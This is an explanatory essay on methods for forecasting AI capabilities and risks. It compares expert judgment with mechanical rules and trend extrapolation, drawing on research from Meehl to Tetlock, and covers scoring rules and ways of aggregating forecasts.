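# Judgment, averages and trend lines: which methods forecast AI capabilities and risks best?

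## What does it mean to combine evidence by judgment or by rule?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Its questions range from narrow ones, such as how well the best system will score on a certain test next December, to broad ones, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Legislators, companies that build data centres and researchers who study the dangers of AI all have to act on some view of these matters. Forecasters express such views as dates and numbers so that other people can check them later.

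Forecasters combine evidence in three main ways. An expert can weigh the evidence mentally and write down what seems likely, often as a scenario, a connected story of future events in order. An organiser can put one question to a pool, a group of people who answer separately, and average the answers with a fixed formula. An analyst can fit a line or curve to years of measurements and extend it into the future. These methods can give very different answers to the same question, so it matters which has the best record.

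### Gathering and combining

The terms for comparing judgment with rules come from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about predicting what people will do, such as whether a student will pass, a parolee will reoffend or a patient will recover. Meehl concentrated on how someone turns a folder of test scores, interview notes and life history into one prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes two ways of doing this. In the informal way, called judgmental combination, a person thinks the material over, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the formal way, called mechanical combination, the person applies an equation, table or other procedure that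 gives the same answer whoever applies it. Grove and Meehl gathered 136 studies that compared the two, and the informal method did clearly better in eight.

Combining evidence mechanically means applying a rule to it. The rule can be a poor one, and a person can apply it by hand. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, work through a hiring decision in which a candidate scores 4 on an ability test, 5 for conscientiousness, 3 for life history and 3 in an interview, all out of 5. One rule adds the scores and gives 15. Another counts the ability test and the interview double and gives 22. Both are mechanical, although the interview score is somebody's impression of the candidate. A manager who reads the four scores, thinks hard and writes three pages of reasons has combined them by judgment, because no rule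 determined the conclusion.

Jack Sawyer, another psychologist, thought Meehl's division left something out. As Pederson (1974) recounts in *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods*, Sawyer argued in 1966 that people can use judgment both to collect information and to combine it, and that a fair comparison of methods has to keep track of both. Information can be collected by judgment, as in an interviewer's impression, or mechanically, as in a multiple-choice test, though many cases fall in between. Sawyer paired each of the two ways of combining evidence with three kinds of evidence (judged, measured, or both), which gave him six methods.

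Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* excerpts a study from Meehl's book in which skilled readers of case files rated a number of fairly specific factors from the notes of a first interview. A crude formula that combined their ratings correlated at 0.52 with how the cases later progressed (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one), in 47 cases that had not been used to build the formula. The same readers also predicted progress directly from the same notes, but those predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. With 47 cases this is one small result, but it shows that experts may be good at judging individual factors and poor at combining them, so asking whether experts are any good is too broad a question.

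The methods of AI forecasting fit on Sawyer's grid like this:

| Evidence | Combined in the head | Combined by a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and impressions | An expert's hunch, or a scenario that rests on impressions | The average of a pool's answers |
| Measurements | An expert who studies the charts and then names a figure | A trend extended by formula |
| Both | A scenario that starts from measured trends | A structural model, which computes a forecast from several linked quantities, some measured and some guessed |

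### One question, three methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, so that people can compare AI systems with each other and over time. Suppose the best system on one benchmark solved 15% of the tasks two years ago, 20% last year and 40% now, and somebody asks whether the best score will reach 70% by the end of next year.

A scenario writer might reason that two companies will release new models in the spring, that these will solve most of the medium-hard tasks, and that the rest need a kind of long planning that models will take longer to master. In this scenario the year ends at 58%, so the writer answers "probably not". Another writer could build a different scenario from the same facts, and there is no set procedure for deriving either one.

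An organiser asks five people for the probability that the score will reach 70%, and they answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 25% and 75%. Each person has combined their evidence by judgment, but the organiser combines the five opinions by a rule. The mean is 25% and the median (the middle answer) is 10%, and which formula to use is a separate question.

An analyst who extrapolates ignores opinions and works from the scores. A straight line through the last two, 20% and 40%, gives 60% next year. It also gives 120% in four years, which is impossible, so analysts often extrapolate the odds instead. A score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 40% means 2 to 3, so the odds have grown by a factor of two and two thirds. The same growth again gives odds of 16 to 9, or a score of 64%. To get a probability, the analyst also needs to know how wrong such forecasts usually are. If the method has typically missed by nine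 points on older benchmarks, and the misses follow a bell curve, the chance of a score of 70% or more is about 25%.

The calculation behind that last figure depends on a person's decision about where to begin the series. If the analyst had started a year earlier and fitted all three scores, the forecast for next year would have been 54% instead of 64%, and the chance of reaching 70% would have been about 4% instead of about 25%. Someone also chose the benchmark and the 70% threshold. The hiring rules above depend on judgment too, since the candidates ranked third and fourth out of five change places depending on which weights the employer prefers.

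The psychologist Robert Holt argued against both Meehl and Sawyer in 1970. In Pederson's summary, Holt held that judgment enters at every stage of prediction, including deciding what to predict, which variables might matter, which instruments to use and whether the data are sound, so it is misleading to sort whole studies into "clinical" and "statistical". Holt wanted researchers to give judges the advantages that a statistician has: a trial sample, feedback on which of their predictions were right, and a second sample for the real test. Critics replied that judges who work like this, with a statistician correlating their estimates with the outcome, are more or less using the statistical method. Both sides have a point. Judgment does go into every rule, but it goes in before the rule produces an answer. Once the rule is fixed, anyone can rerun it, change the start date and see how much the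 result depended on that choice, which nobody can do with a hunch.

The line between judgment and rule also blurs on the judgment side, since most people who write scenarios about AI have looked at trend charts first. Meijer and colleagues describe two mixed procedures from hiring that resemble ones used in AI forecasting. In one, a person's overall impression becomes one more number in the formula. In the other, the formula runs first and the person may then adjust the total, so the final step is a judgment. A forecaster who looks at a trend line and lowers its estimate is using the second procedure. A language model that reads the news and returns a probability is harder to classify. Grove and Meehl counted computer programs as mechanical if their output was exactly reproducible. A language model can meet that condition, but nobody can write down how much each article contributed to its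 answer.

### Scoring a forecast

A question can be scored once it resolves, meaning that someone compares what happened with terms fixed beforehand. For the invented benchmark, the terms would have to settle whether unreleased systems count, how much computing a system may use on each task, and whose measurement decides. If the terms are vague, every forecaster can claim success afterwards. This problem is worst for scenarios, because a reader first has to break the story into dated claims, and two readers may do that differently.

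Given an outcome, the usual measure is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. Suppose the benchmark does reach 70%. The median of the pool, 10%, costs (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81, and the mean, 25%, costs (1 − 0.25)² = 0.56. If the benchmark falls short, the same forecasts cost 0.01 and 0.06. (Some publications add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

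Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. If an event's real chance is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected Brier score works out at (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, and it vanishes when *p* equals *q*, so the best policy is to state one's honest belief. Statisticians call scores with this property proper. The logarithmic score also has it. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats near-certainty:

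| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 1.39 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gave a 0.1% chance to something that then happened does barely worse than one who gave it 1%. Under the logarithmic score, the gap between them is as wide as the gap between 10% and 1%, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty. This difference between the scores hardly matters for forecasts of next year's benchmark results, but it matters a good deal for rare disasters, where forecasters may disagree only about whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

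Calibration is a separate quality. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, events given 30% about 30% of the time, and so on. This is possible without knowing anything about the individual cases. If 30% of the questions on a long list turn out "yes", someone who answers 30% to every one is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who knows enough about the individual questions to answer 90% to some and 10% to the others, with those proportions turning out "yes", is equally well calibrated but has a better score of 0.09.

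How good a score of 0.09 is depends on how hard the questions were, so scorers compare forecasts with a baseline that takes no skill. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25. A better baseline is the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. If five of twenty earlier benchmarks gained 30 points in a year from a similar starting score, the base rate for the invented question is 25%. For quantities, one baseline is the no-change forecast, the prediction that the figure will stay where it is, here at 40%. This is notoriously hard to beat for exchange rates, which wander up and down. The best score on an AI benchmark never falls and usually climbs, so anyone who expects progress will beat the no-change forecast, and simply extending the recent trend gives a tougher baseline.

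### How much a record proves

If the benchmark in the earlier example reached 70%, the outcome would favour the 25% forecast over the 10% forecast, but only by a factor of two and a half, the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. An event forecast at 10% should still happen one time in ten. If the two forecasters gave these same answers to a long series of unrelated questions, and the true probability were always 25%, the better forecaster would lead by an average of 0.0225 Brier points a question. Chance would typically shift that difference by about 0.13 on any one question, so it would take more than 130 questions for the lead to reach twice its standard error.

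It is harder to tell skill from luck when there are many forecasters. If a hundred people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right and look skilled. Meehl raised the same problem with the claim that the best clinician, at least, can beat the formula. In a passage Pollock quotes, he asked for studies over time to find out whether the good clinician stays good or is only "the momentarily luckiest fellow" in a group of mediocre guessers.

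Superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, are the best-known attempt to meet that demand. The first were identified in a competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers picked out roughly the top 2% of its volunteers and tracked how they did afterwards. Their reputation rests on repeated success across many questions rather than a few lucky guesses. But most of the questions were about geopolitics, such as elections, treaties and conflicts, and most resolved within a year or so, so the skill may not carry over to AI.

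The calculation above also requires the 130 questions to be unrelated, and questions about AI seldom are. If companies find a better way of training models, scores in coding, mathematics and science all jump in the same year, and a forecaster who expected slow progress is wrong about all of them. When the outcomes of *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, the questions carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Even with a mild correlation of 0.1, 130 questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above ten. An election in one country and a treaty in another have little to do with each other, so a long list of geopolitical questions carries much more information than an equally long list about one year of AI progress.

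## What did studies outside AI find when judgment was tested against rules?

Grove and Meehl trace the earliest comparison of experts with formulas to 1928, long before Meehl's book, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as the crime, the sentence, age and earlier offences, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists judged the same people. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

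In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation. The equation used only an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors had these plus interest and personality inventories, an eight-page form, further test scores and a personal interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but the equation accounted for 8% more of the variation in men's grades.

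A study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia found a much wider gap. Phyllis Wittman built a scale of 30 items, some quite impressionistic, and chose the weights by hand from earlier research. The scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome groups, compared with about 45% for the psychiatrists. The hospital's staff also judged the outcomes, which if anything should have made their own predictions look more accurate.

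By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 such comparisons, and clinicians did not hold up as the better predictors in any of them. Some psychologists objected on principle. Gordon Allport had argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from that group has an 80% chance of reoffending. But a parole board deciding a thousand cases will make more mistakes if it ignores the frequencies. Allport's objection has more force when there is only one case.

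### How often rules won, and by how much

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) gives the full analysis of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl had described. The studies all concerned health or human behaviour and contained 617 comparisons. Grove's team excluded any study in which the formula had information that the clinician lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the clinician had extra information.

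Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring one method only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 were roughly ties. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. So in nearly half the studies the clinicians were about as accurate as the formula, though using them would usually have cost more.

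Clinicians beat the formula in only eight studies. If the two methods were equally good, clinicians should have won about as often as formulas did. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but the eight studies had no field, profession or type of data in common. Training and experience made little difference to how clinicians compared with the formula.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, compared experts with formulas in hiring and university admissions. They combined 17 studies in which both worked, as nearly as possible, from the same data. Predictions of job performance correlated with the outcome at 0.44 when a formula combined the data and at 0.28 when experts did, even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations well. The corresponding figures were 0.58 and 0.48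 for grades, 0.31 and 0.16 for success in job training, and 0.42 and 0.36 for promotion. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm hiring three in ten applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system when people rather than a formula combine the results.

Formulas and experts nearly tied, at 0.47 and 0.46, only on academic results other than grades, such as completing a degree. The experts' figure there is based on only 161 students, and it would have been about 0.38 without one sample of 38 in which faculty ratings reached 0.74. A formula also always looks better on the group it was fitted to than it will on the next one. Under the strictest correction for this, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though judgment did not come out ahead on any.

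### Why a crude formula beats the expert it imitates

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon, showed that a formula's weights hardly need fitting for it to predict well. He calls a formula "proper" if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome, and "improper" if they come from anywhere else, such as a guess, a copy of an expert's habits or a random draw.

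To copy an expert, a researcher fits a formula to the expert's predictions for many cases, ignoring the actual outcomes. The formula then replaces the expert, a method psychologists call bootstrapping. To make a random formula, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan put all the variables on a common scale, fixed the direction of each one in advance (higher test scores predict better grades, for example) and drew the sizes of the weights at random. They did this 10,000 times for each task. The table gives the correlation of each method's predictions with the outcome.

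| Task | Expert or judge | Formula copying the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

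The copy beat the judge in every row, even though everything in it came from the judge. The average random formula did about as well as the copy, and equal weights did better than both. Equal weights also beat fitted weights in three of the four rows that include a figure for them.

Consistency explains the first of these results. A judge who looks at the same file twice may reach two different conclusions, and may weigh an interview heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next. A formula applies the same weights every time. Psychologists write a judge's accuracy as roughly *Rₑ* × *G* × *Rₛ*, provided the judge has no valid insight that a weighted sum would miss. *Rₑ* is how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome, *G* is how closely the judge's usual weighting agrees with that best sum, and *Rₛ* is how consistently the judge applies the usual weighting. If these are 0.6, 0.9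 and 0.7, the judge's accuracy is 0.38. A formula that copies the judge's usual weighting raises *Rₛ* to 1 and accuracy to 0.54, with no new knowledge.

Random weights work because the exact weights matter less than one might expect. If two unrelated variables are on the same scale, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double produce totals that correlate at 0.80. Equal weights also let the errors of separate clues cancel. If four clues each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome and at 0.2 with one another, their sum correlates with the outcome at 1.2/√(4 + 12 × 0.2), or 0.47. The clues must be on a common scale, because if an exam score in the hundreds is added to a grade average below four, the grades barely affect the total. This may be why Grove and Meehl found that sums of raw scores did less well than fitted formulas.

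Formulas still need experts to supply their inputs. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did predict survival. Like the case-file readers in Meehl's book, the doctors judged individual features well but combined them poorly.

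Dawes knew of one published case in which bootstrapping, or replacing judges with formulas that copy them, did not beat the judges. Loan officers who had to say which of 60 firms would go bankrupt got 44.4 right on average, and the formulas that copied them got 43.3. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg noticed that some of the financial ratios were badly skewed. Once these were rescaled, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they copied. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 firms correctly, beating 31 of the 43 officers.

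A formula can outperform judgment and still predict poorly in absolute terms. A dean complained that correlations of 0.4 for a formula and 0.2 for an admissions committee were both close to nothing. Dawes answered that accounting for 16% of the variation was better than accounting for 4%, and asked why anyone assumed the rest was predictable.

### Political experts and forecasting competitions

The studies so far tested predictions about one person among many similar people. Forecasts of politics and business are closer to AI forecasting, because they concern how a situation will change over time. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on about twenty years of such forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three futures: no change, more of something (such as growth or repression), or less of it.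 The experts gave each a probability, and Tetlock compared their scores with those of random guessing and of several rules.

Experts who explained everything through one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, scored worse than random guessing. Foxes, who drew on many small ideas and changed their minds more readily, scored better than random guessing. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that knowing more about a subject raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

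The rules varied in accuracy. In the scores listed in Overcoming Bias's *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, statistical models fitted to past values of the quantity being forecast and related ones did best by far. Crude rules that extended each case's own recent trend also beat the foxes, and a cautious version beat an aggressive one. But a rule that expected outcomes to occur as often as they had in the recent past only tied with the hedgehogs, and a broader version of it scored worse than they did. A mechanical forecast can therefore be worse than a bad expert's if it uses the wrong past data.

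The experts also worked alone, as Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* notes, which is not the best way to use human judgment. Their individual scores don't show how well a pool of them would have done. Tetlock's later tournaments could test the effect of pooling.

The M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, mostly compared rules with each other. Organisers withheld the latest values of real data series, such as company sales or industrial output, and scored each method on how well it predicted them. The first competition used 1,001 series. Complicated statistical methods did not reliably beat simple ones such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones the most weight. Averaging the forecasts of several methods usually beat the individual methods in the average.

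Critics complained that real forecasters have more to go on than past numbers, so the second competition gave 29 series to five forecasters and let them question the companies that had supplied most of the data. The access made little or no difference to accuracy.

Complex methods did better in later rounds. The fourth, in 2018, covered 100,000 series, and the winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of methods, but every entry that relied on machine learning alone was less accurate than a simple average of three standard formulas. In the fifth, in 2020, entrants predicted sales of thousands of related products at Walmart, and machine learning methods took the top places. Complex methods seem to need many related series to learn from. Benchmark histories in AI are few and short, more like the data in the first competition.

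### When judgment deserves trust

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for judgment. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema this week, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, Meehl accepted this but thought that clinicians rarely have evidence as clear as a broken leg.

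The later research supports Meehl, at least in these fields. If experts often spotted valid exceptions, their judgments would contain accurate information beyond what a weighted sum captures. Kuncel and colleagues report that when researchers measure this extra information, it is usually zero or very small. If a formula is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, an expert who overrules it gains only by picking out cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, so an expert who sees exceptions everywhere will do worse than one who never looks for them.

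Some experts do have remarkable intuitions, however. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out which of these intuitions to trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions under pressure without comparing options. One of their examples is nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but discussing particular incidents with researchers revealed a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

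Kahneman and Klein concluded that expert judgment is reliable only when two conditions hold. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess players and nurses meet both conditions. Stock pickers fail the first, because any public clue to a share's future is already in its price. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor was often right about which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. Experts can feel confident whether or not the conditions hold, and an expert who is skilled at one task may be unskilled at a closely related one.

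On this view, the studies that Meehl started come mostly from fields where the clues are weak. People have trouble detecting weak patterns and applying them consistently, and a formula has neither problem. Tetlock's experts did no better at long-range political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein say that the task is simply impossible. That seems too strong for Tetlock's questions as a whole, because the fitted models did find some pattern in the same events.

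### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Kahneman and Klein also list what a rule needs: the right variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, enough at stake to justify the effort, and conditions stable enough that the rule is unlikely to become obsolete. AI capability forecasts meet the second requirement fairly well, at least over a year or two, because benchmark scores are numerical and available on time. Forecasts of catastrophic risk do not meet it at all, since there are no past AI catastrophes to fit a formula to, and a low probability for this century can't be scored within the forecaster's lifetime.

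The requirement for similar cases is harder to satisfy. Burgess had 3,000 parolees, but there is only one history of AI. A forecaster can treat each benchmark as a separate case, although benchmarks tend to rise together. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations for each variable before they beat equal weights, so a forecaster with 30 benchmarks could fit two variables at most, even if the benchmarks were independent. Allport's objection therefore applies to AI forecasts in a way it did not to parole decisions.

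Stability is the most disputed requirement. Employers had objected that formulas go out of date as jobs change, and Kuncel and colleagues replied that a weighted sum keeps most of its predictive power unless a variable that used to help begins to hurt. This applies only partly to AI. More computing power will probably remain an advantage, so a rule could still predict which of two companies will have the better model. But correlation measures whether predictions put cases in the right order, which is what an employer choosing between applicants needs. Forecasting when AI will reach a given level requires the size of the effect, and a wrong weight can put the date off by years.

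Judgment won't necessarily do better where these requirements fail. Someone forecasting next year's benchmark scores gets feedback once a year, far less practice than a nurse gets in a month, and someone forecasting catastrophe gets none. A rule, however, can be written without any outcomes. In the 1970s, the Denver police and their critics were fighting over a new type of bullet. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the available bullets for stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, then weighted the three equally because the policymakers could not agree on weights. The bullet they found had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. Researchers could combine expert ratings of AI dangers in the same open and consistent way, but they would have no outcomes to check the results against.

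## Why does averaging forecasters help, and which average should be used?

A plain average of people's forecasts is an equal-weights formula like those Dawes tested, with forecasts in place of test scores. It doesn't have to be fitted to past outcomes, which suits questions about AI, and a short proof shows that averaging helps.

### What averaging does to errors

Suppose several people give probabilities for one event. Call each person's forecast *p* and the mean of all the forecasts *m*, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A person's error splits into two parts, *p* − *y* = (*p* − *m*) + (*m* − *y*). Squaring it gives (*p* − *m*)² + (*m* − *y*)² + 2(*p* − *m*)(*m* − *y*). Averaged over everyone, the last term vanishes, because distances from a mean add up to zero. What remains can be rearranged as follows:

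squared error of the mean = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

If five forecasters give an event probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.980, 0.903, 0.810, 0.640 and 0.160, which average 0.699. The mean forecast, 19.2%, scores (1 − 0.192)² = 0.653, which is better by 0.046, the variance of the forecasts. If the event does not happen, the individual scores average 0.083 and the mean forecast scores 0.037. The gain is 0.046 either way because it depends only on how much the forecasters disagree.

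The average squared error is also what an organiser should expect from picking one of the five at random. So the mean never does worse than a random pick does on average, and it does better whenever people disagree. It can still do worse than the best member of the group, here the one who said 60%, but nobody knew beforehand who that would be. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) proved in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* that the average improves substantially on a random expert, even in the worst case, provided that each additional expert's knowledge adds less than it would have added on its own.

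The identity also holds for quantities, where the limits of averaging are easier to see. Suppose the best score on a benchmark turns out to be 70. Five people who forecast 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 have an average squared error of 200 and a variance of 200, so their mean is exactly right. Five others who forecast 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 have an average squared error of 450 and a variance of 50. Their mean of 50 has a squared error of 400, because all five forecasts were too low and averaging cannot correct an error in the same direction.

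More generally, suppose everyone's forecast is off by the same amount *b*, plus a personal error that is independent of other people's and has mean zero and variance *s*². The mean of *n* forecasts then has an expected squared error of *b*² + *s*²/*n*. Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term, so if a thousand people all underestimate AI progress for the same reason, their average will underestimate it too.

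### Four rules applied to the same forecasts

Instead of taking the mean of the five forecasts, we could take the median, which is 10%, or average the log-odds. The forecasts correspond to odds of 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9, 1 to 4 and 3 to 2, whose logarithms are −4.60, −2.94, −2.20, −1.39 and 0.41. These average −2.14, which converts back to 10.5%. Extremizing then multiplies the average log-odds by a factor above 1. With a factor of 1.5, −2.14 becomes −3.22, or 3.9%.

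| Rule | Combined forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.2% | 0.653 | 0.037 |
| Median | 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| Average of log-odds | 10.5% | 0.801 | 0.011 |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 3.9% | 0.924 | 0.001 |

The best-scoring rule over many such questions depends on how often the events happen. Extremizing beats the plain log-odds average here only if events like this one happen less than about 7% of the time, which is halfway between the extremized forecast of 3.9% and the plain average of 10.5%.

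The mean of the probabilities makes most sense when probably only one forecaster is right and nobody can tell which. If one inspector gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing today and another gives it one in a million, the mean is 25% and the log-odds average is 0.1%. The 0.1% figure would be a poor reason to drive across. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a milder example, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener doesn't know which to trust. The mean is then 5.5% and the log-odds average is 3.2%.

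Averaging log-odds suits a group whose members hold different pieces of evidence, because evidence multiplies odds. If all five forecasters learn something that doubles the odds of the event, the odds from their log-odds average also double, so the organiser gets the same result by averaging before or after the news. With the mean of their probabilities, the order matters, because averaging the updated forecasts gives 27.6% but updating the old average gives 32.2%.

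One rash answer can dominate a log-odds average. If the person at 1% says 0.001% instead, the log-odds average falls from 10.5% to 2.9%, while the mean barely changes. A single answer of zero makes the log-odds average zero. This matters most for very small probabilities, such as those some people give for an AI catastrophe.

The median stays at 10% in all these cases, so it protects well against joke answers and typing errors. But it also doesn't change when an extreme forecaster has good reasons. If the person at 60% gets inside information and moves to 99%, the median is still 10%.

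### Why extremizing works, and how it backfires

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averages tend to be too close to 50%. One cause is that probabilities stop at 0 and 100%. If an event's real chance is 2%, a careless forecaster can guess 18 points too high but at most 2 points too low, so random errors raise the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this problem, and the log-odds average arguably does too. The other cause affects all three averages. Forecasters stay cautious because they know they have not seen all the evidence, but the group as a whole has seen more than any one member.

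*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates the second cause with coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and somebody draws one at random. Two forecasters each see a flip of that coin land heads and estimate the probability that it has two heads. The odds start at 1 to 1, and heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so both say 2 to 1, or 67%. If they saw the same flip, their combined estimate should also be 67%. If they saw different flips, the second flip doubles the odds again, to 4 to 1, so their combined estimate should be 80%.

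The mean, the median and the log-odds average all give 67% in both cases. Extremizing by a factor of 2 squares the odds and gives 80%, which is right if the forecasters saw different flips and overconfident if they saw the same one. The right factor depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and an organiser can't work that out from the forecasts alone because they are the same in both cases.

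Extremizing can also push in the wrong direction. Suppose the basket holds nine fair coins and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see one flip of a coin drawn from it land heads, and each puts the odds that the coin is two-headed at 2 to 9, or 18%. If they saw different flips, the combined odds should be 4 to 9, or 31%. The usual formula moves forecasts away from 50%, so with a factor of 2 it turns 18% into 5%. It should have raised the forecast, because the evidence had moved both forecasters up from 10%. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore extremize away from the prior, the probability people would give before seeing any evidence, and they prove that this gives a much better guarantee than any method that ignores the prior. The difficulty in applying this to AI questions is agreeing on the prior.

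Extremizing corrects for caution in a group with varied evidence, but it makes a shared mistake worse. If everyone relies on the same outdated view and their pooled forecast is 30% when the real chance is 60%, extremizing by 1.5 lowers the forecast to 22%.

### What the geopolitical tournaments found

The best evidence on these rules comes from the IARPA competition that produced the superforecasters. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, won the competition. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team also did better than the simple average of the crowd. Most of the project's studies use the doubled Brier score, on which answering 50% scores 0.5, and the figures from them below are on that scale.

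Some of the gain in accuracy came before any averaging. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes two years of experiments with 199 questions, which stayed open for about three months on average. Volunteers were randomly assigned to work alone, to work alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or to work in teams that exchanged articles and arguments. Some also got about 45 minutes of training in probability, which helped in both years. In the first year, people who saw others' forecasts did better than those who did not, and teams did better than both. Here the benefit of sharing information outweighed any harm from forecasters picking up each other's errors.

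In the second year, the project put the top 60 performers from the first year, called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Their average score on forecasts made in a question's first week was 0.25, compared with 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last week, the scores were 0.07 and 0.26. So the superforecasters were about as accurate at the start of a question as the untrained forecasters were at the end. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the superforecasters' own skill from the effect of working with skilled teammates.

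Other studies compared formulas for combining forecasts. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Their formula, which averages log-odds and extremizes the result with a single fitted factor, beat several widely used alternatives. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner et al. (2014) compared formulas that recalibrate forecasts before or after averaging them. Among those that treated all forecasters alike, the best recalibrated the individual forecasts, then averaged the log-odds. It lowered the Brier score by 26.7% relative to simple averaging and did better on 86% of the questions. A version that allowed for differences between individuals did about as well, lowering the score by 28.2% and doing better on 85% of the questions.

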